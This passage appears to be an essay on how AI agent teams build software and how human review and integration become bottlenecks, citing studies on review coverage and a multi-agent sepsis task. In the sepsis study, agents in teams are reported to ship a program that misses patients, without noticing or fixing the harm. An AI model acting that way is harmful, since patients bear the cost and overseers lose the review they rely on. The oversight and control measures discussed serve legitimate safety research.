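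*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives an example of an interface that changes midway. A shop's software marks each order as "active" or "cancelled", and "cancelled" covers both orders that customers cancelled and orders that closed automatically because no payment arrived. The shop then wants a third label, "expired", for the unpaid orders. One agent adds it to the central system while another updates the code that customers' apps use, but the two agents have different versions of what the labels mean. Each agent's code can be correct by itself and still produce errors when the shop combines them.

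Agents can add the label everywhere in very little time. The harder questions are about what it should mean:

- What happens if a payment succeeds just after the order has expired?
- Can anyone tell which of the old "cancelled" orders were really unpaid?
- What should an old version of the app do with a label it doesn't recognise?
- When should the sales statistics start using the new meaning?

The late payment alone involves a trade-off. If the shop honours the order, it may find that it has already sold the last item to someone else. If it refunds the money, it loses a sale and annoys a customer. The planner has finished its job, and no worker's brief covers the decision.

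The owner could call the planner again, and each new call would also be bounded, since the planner would receive the goal and the current state of the work and return a revised plan. But somebody has to notice that the plan needs revising, and somebody has to keep an accurate record of what every worker has done and assumed. If people do this, plan approval still keeps every AI task bounded. An AI system doing it would have to watch the whole project until it ends, and splitting this into hundreds of short calls changes little if each call continues from the notes of the last.

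Planning as a service is therefore most convincing when interfaces seldom change. Suppose each interface has a 1% chance of changing in any week of a 20-week project. With 20 interfaces, the owner can expect four changes and could study each revised plan carefully. With 1,000, the owner can expect 200 changes, or ten a week.

### How many questions reach the top

Conflicts between parts also take up human attention. Suppose a project has 1,000 modules in groups of ten, and each group settles its own conflicts. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs of modules. Each group contains 45 pairs, so the 100 groups contain 4,500 in total. The other 495,000 pairs span two groups.

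If 0.1% of those pairs conflict, 495 questions reach the person at the top, who needs about three working weeks to answer them at 15 minutes each. If 1% conflict, the number rises to 4,950 and the time to about 31 working weeks.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of modules. With 2,000 modules and the lower rate of conflict, 1,990 questions reach the top, four times as many as before. So if AI workers double the number of modules and nothing else improves, the work of joining them quadruples.

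If conflicts are spread evenly, a layer of middle managers would settle only a small share of the questions. Suppose the 100 groups form ten divisions, each with a manager who settles conflicts between its groups. Only 45,000 of the 495,000 pairs lie within a division, so the managers would settle 45 of the 495 questions and the other 450 would still reach the top.

The result is very different if the project is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. Suppose 1% of pairs that span two groups in the same division conflict, but only 0.01% of pairs that span two divisions do. There are again 495 conflicts, but the managers settle 450 and only 45 reach the top. A good choice of divisions therefore matters much more than the extra layer. The managers also need to know the owner's trade-offs, so if they are AI systems, ten of them now have jobs that are not bounded.

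Nobody has measured these rates for real projects. One good rule can settle dozens of conflicts at once, as the lunch rule did for the foyer, which pushes the sum too high. The sum also leaves out conflicts among three or more parts, which pushes it too low.

Some teams at Anthropic already treat human attention as scarce. They tell agents to batch their questions so a person can answer them in one sitting, and some have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages people see. On one team with a long backlog, people first reviewed every decision and marked the ones that needed human judgement, then taught the agents to raise such decisions themselves. This is sensible for familiar kinds of conflict, but an agent that filters questions also has to recognise trade-offs the owner would care about that nobody marked during training.

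### Faster coding and slower releases

Software provides the best evidence on whether joining is a bottleneck, because programmers' tools record each stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

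| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits, or saved sets of changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests, or changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

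They attribute the pattern to the human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. That explanation fits the steady decline down the table. But developers publish a release only when they have a reason to, and one release may now contain more than it used to. So the gap between 180% and 30% probably overstates how much output people have yet to integrate.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what happens to the people who put the pieces of work together. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling accepted changes per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only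 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the 89% applied in early 2025, the number of changes that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold. Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment both before and after, so these approvals rose with the number of pull requests. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against slow damage, such as code becoming harder to understand and change.

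This was a single company with unlimited AI budgets, but there are similar signs elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of their colleagues' pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share hardly changed over time. For developers who run fleets of agents, it fell below 30%. The rate for the same kind of developer was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents explain only part of the difference.

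### Problems that no agent owns

Review can also fail because nobody is responsible for the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent divided a job into eight parts for eight coding agents that could not message each other. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

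No program could both treat enough sepsis patients and keep costs low enough. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating only 27 and discharging the other 73 would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and none of the eight parts included that choice.

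With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A model that works safely in a team on one task may therefore not do so on another.

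Srinivasan and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, less likely to notice the harm it would do, and less likely to try to fix the harm if they noticed it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the gap in the news task less clearly.

The researchers then tried several changes to the team. The table shows how much each one raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged across the models.

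| Arrangement | Gain over the original team |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15 points |
| A named safety lead | 26 points |
| A specification and a lead | 32 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every agent that it was responsible for the safety of the whole. The written specification seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious in its own part, so it is useful to an owner who wants to keep tasks bounded. It did little to make agents test the program or take responsibility for it.

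The most effective single remedy was to name one of the eight coding agents as lead, with orders to make the whole system safe and permission to change any file. The lead's task was therefore not bounded in scope. An owner could give that role to a person instead, although Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this. The person would need the time and skill to run the joined system and the authority to change any part of it.

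### What people did in the Fermat project

The Fermat project seems to show that people need to do very little of this work. The only human mathematical input Anthropic reports came from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who occasionally gave the agents instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", meaning that a particular piece of geometry was urgent. Such instructions left the agents to decide how to divide the work.

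By November 2026, even that guidance was unnecessary. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher during the run. A lead agent had instructions to split the problem among 999 helpers. The new proof was a seventh as long as the first.

People had still divided the work into its largest pieces beforehand. They gave the agents 59 intermediate results to prove on the way to the theorem, the definitions those results needed, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier project. They also limited the agents by running each one in a sandbox with no internet access and having a separate program check every command and file edit before it took effect.

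But the project needed so little human judgement mainly because a valid proof involves no trade-offs. This is like a conflict rate of zero in the 1,000-module calculation, where no questions reach the top however many modules there are. The shop's late payments and the sepsis program are different, because an owner can't use an automatic check to find out how much money a missed case is worth.

### The pressure to hand over integration

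The model in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study explains why firms will want AI to join the work as well as do it. Each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with new effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor A and the new effort stays the same, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when the earlier output rises by 1%. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate σ at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for review.

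Suppose θ is 0.5 at every stage. If AI doubles the output of the stage just before release, releases rise by 21%. If it multiplies that output by ten, they rise by 26%, and even unlimited earlier work would not raise them further. Doubling the output two stages before release raises releases by only 9%, but doubling the capacity of the release stage itself doubles them. Once AI can produce the parts with little effort, reducing that effort further adds almost nothing to releases, and nearly all the remaining gain comes from automating the human stages.

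Other theories support the same conclusion. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, improving the weakest task adds the most value, and the weakest task is likely to be the one done by a person with 4,950 questions to answer. Colfer and Baldwin's review suggests that people who join parts need to know what is inside them. People learn much of this by making parts, so if AI systems make all of them, human integrators will probably become worse at their job as well as slower. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that where agents are faster or cheaper, some institutions will come to consist only of agents.

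For now, agents' weaknesses limit this. According to the same article, agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble working together as long-lived equals. Joining parts often requires the second kind of cooperation. An owner shouldn't rely on this weakness lasting, since developers have strong reasons to fix it.

The most direct way to relieve the pressure is to reduce conflicts. Good design rules do this, as do automatic checks on the combined result where the goal allows them. Larger modules also help because more conflicts then arise within a single worker's task, but each worker sees more of the project.

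Another way is to delegate small trade-offs within limits. The society might let an AI system settle any conflict that costs less than £200 and send the rest to a person. If nine in ten of the 4,950 conflicts fall below that limit, the person handles only 495. The other 4,455 decisions could together commit up to £891,000, so the system would also need a limit on the total. These limits restrict the system's power even though its task requires some knowledge of the owner's values. Conflicts over things without a price, such as who feels welcome, are harder to delegate this way.

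Owners can also limit production to what people can review. He and his colleagues advise firms to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide beforehand which changes may skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read. Some teams at Anthropic cap how much work their agents do each day for this reason.

A cap puts a firm at a disadvantage if its rivals don't have one. Rules that apply to every firm, from a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, would remove most of that disadvantage. Such a rule might require a named person to accept the finished system, with a right to refuse that the firm can't override. Wang and Liu distinguish this kind of authority from an ordinary approval step, which a single top manager may be able to overrule. The rule would also have to limit how much one person may accept in a week, because a right to refuse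 protects nobody if the person holding it has no time to examine the system.
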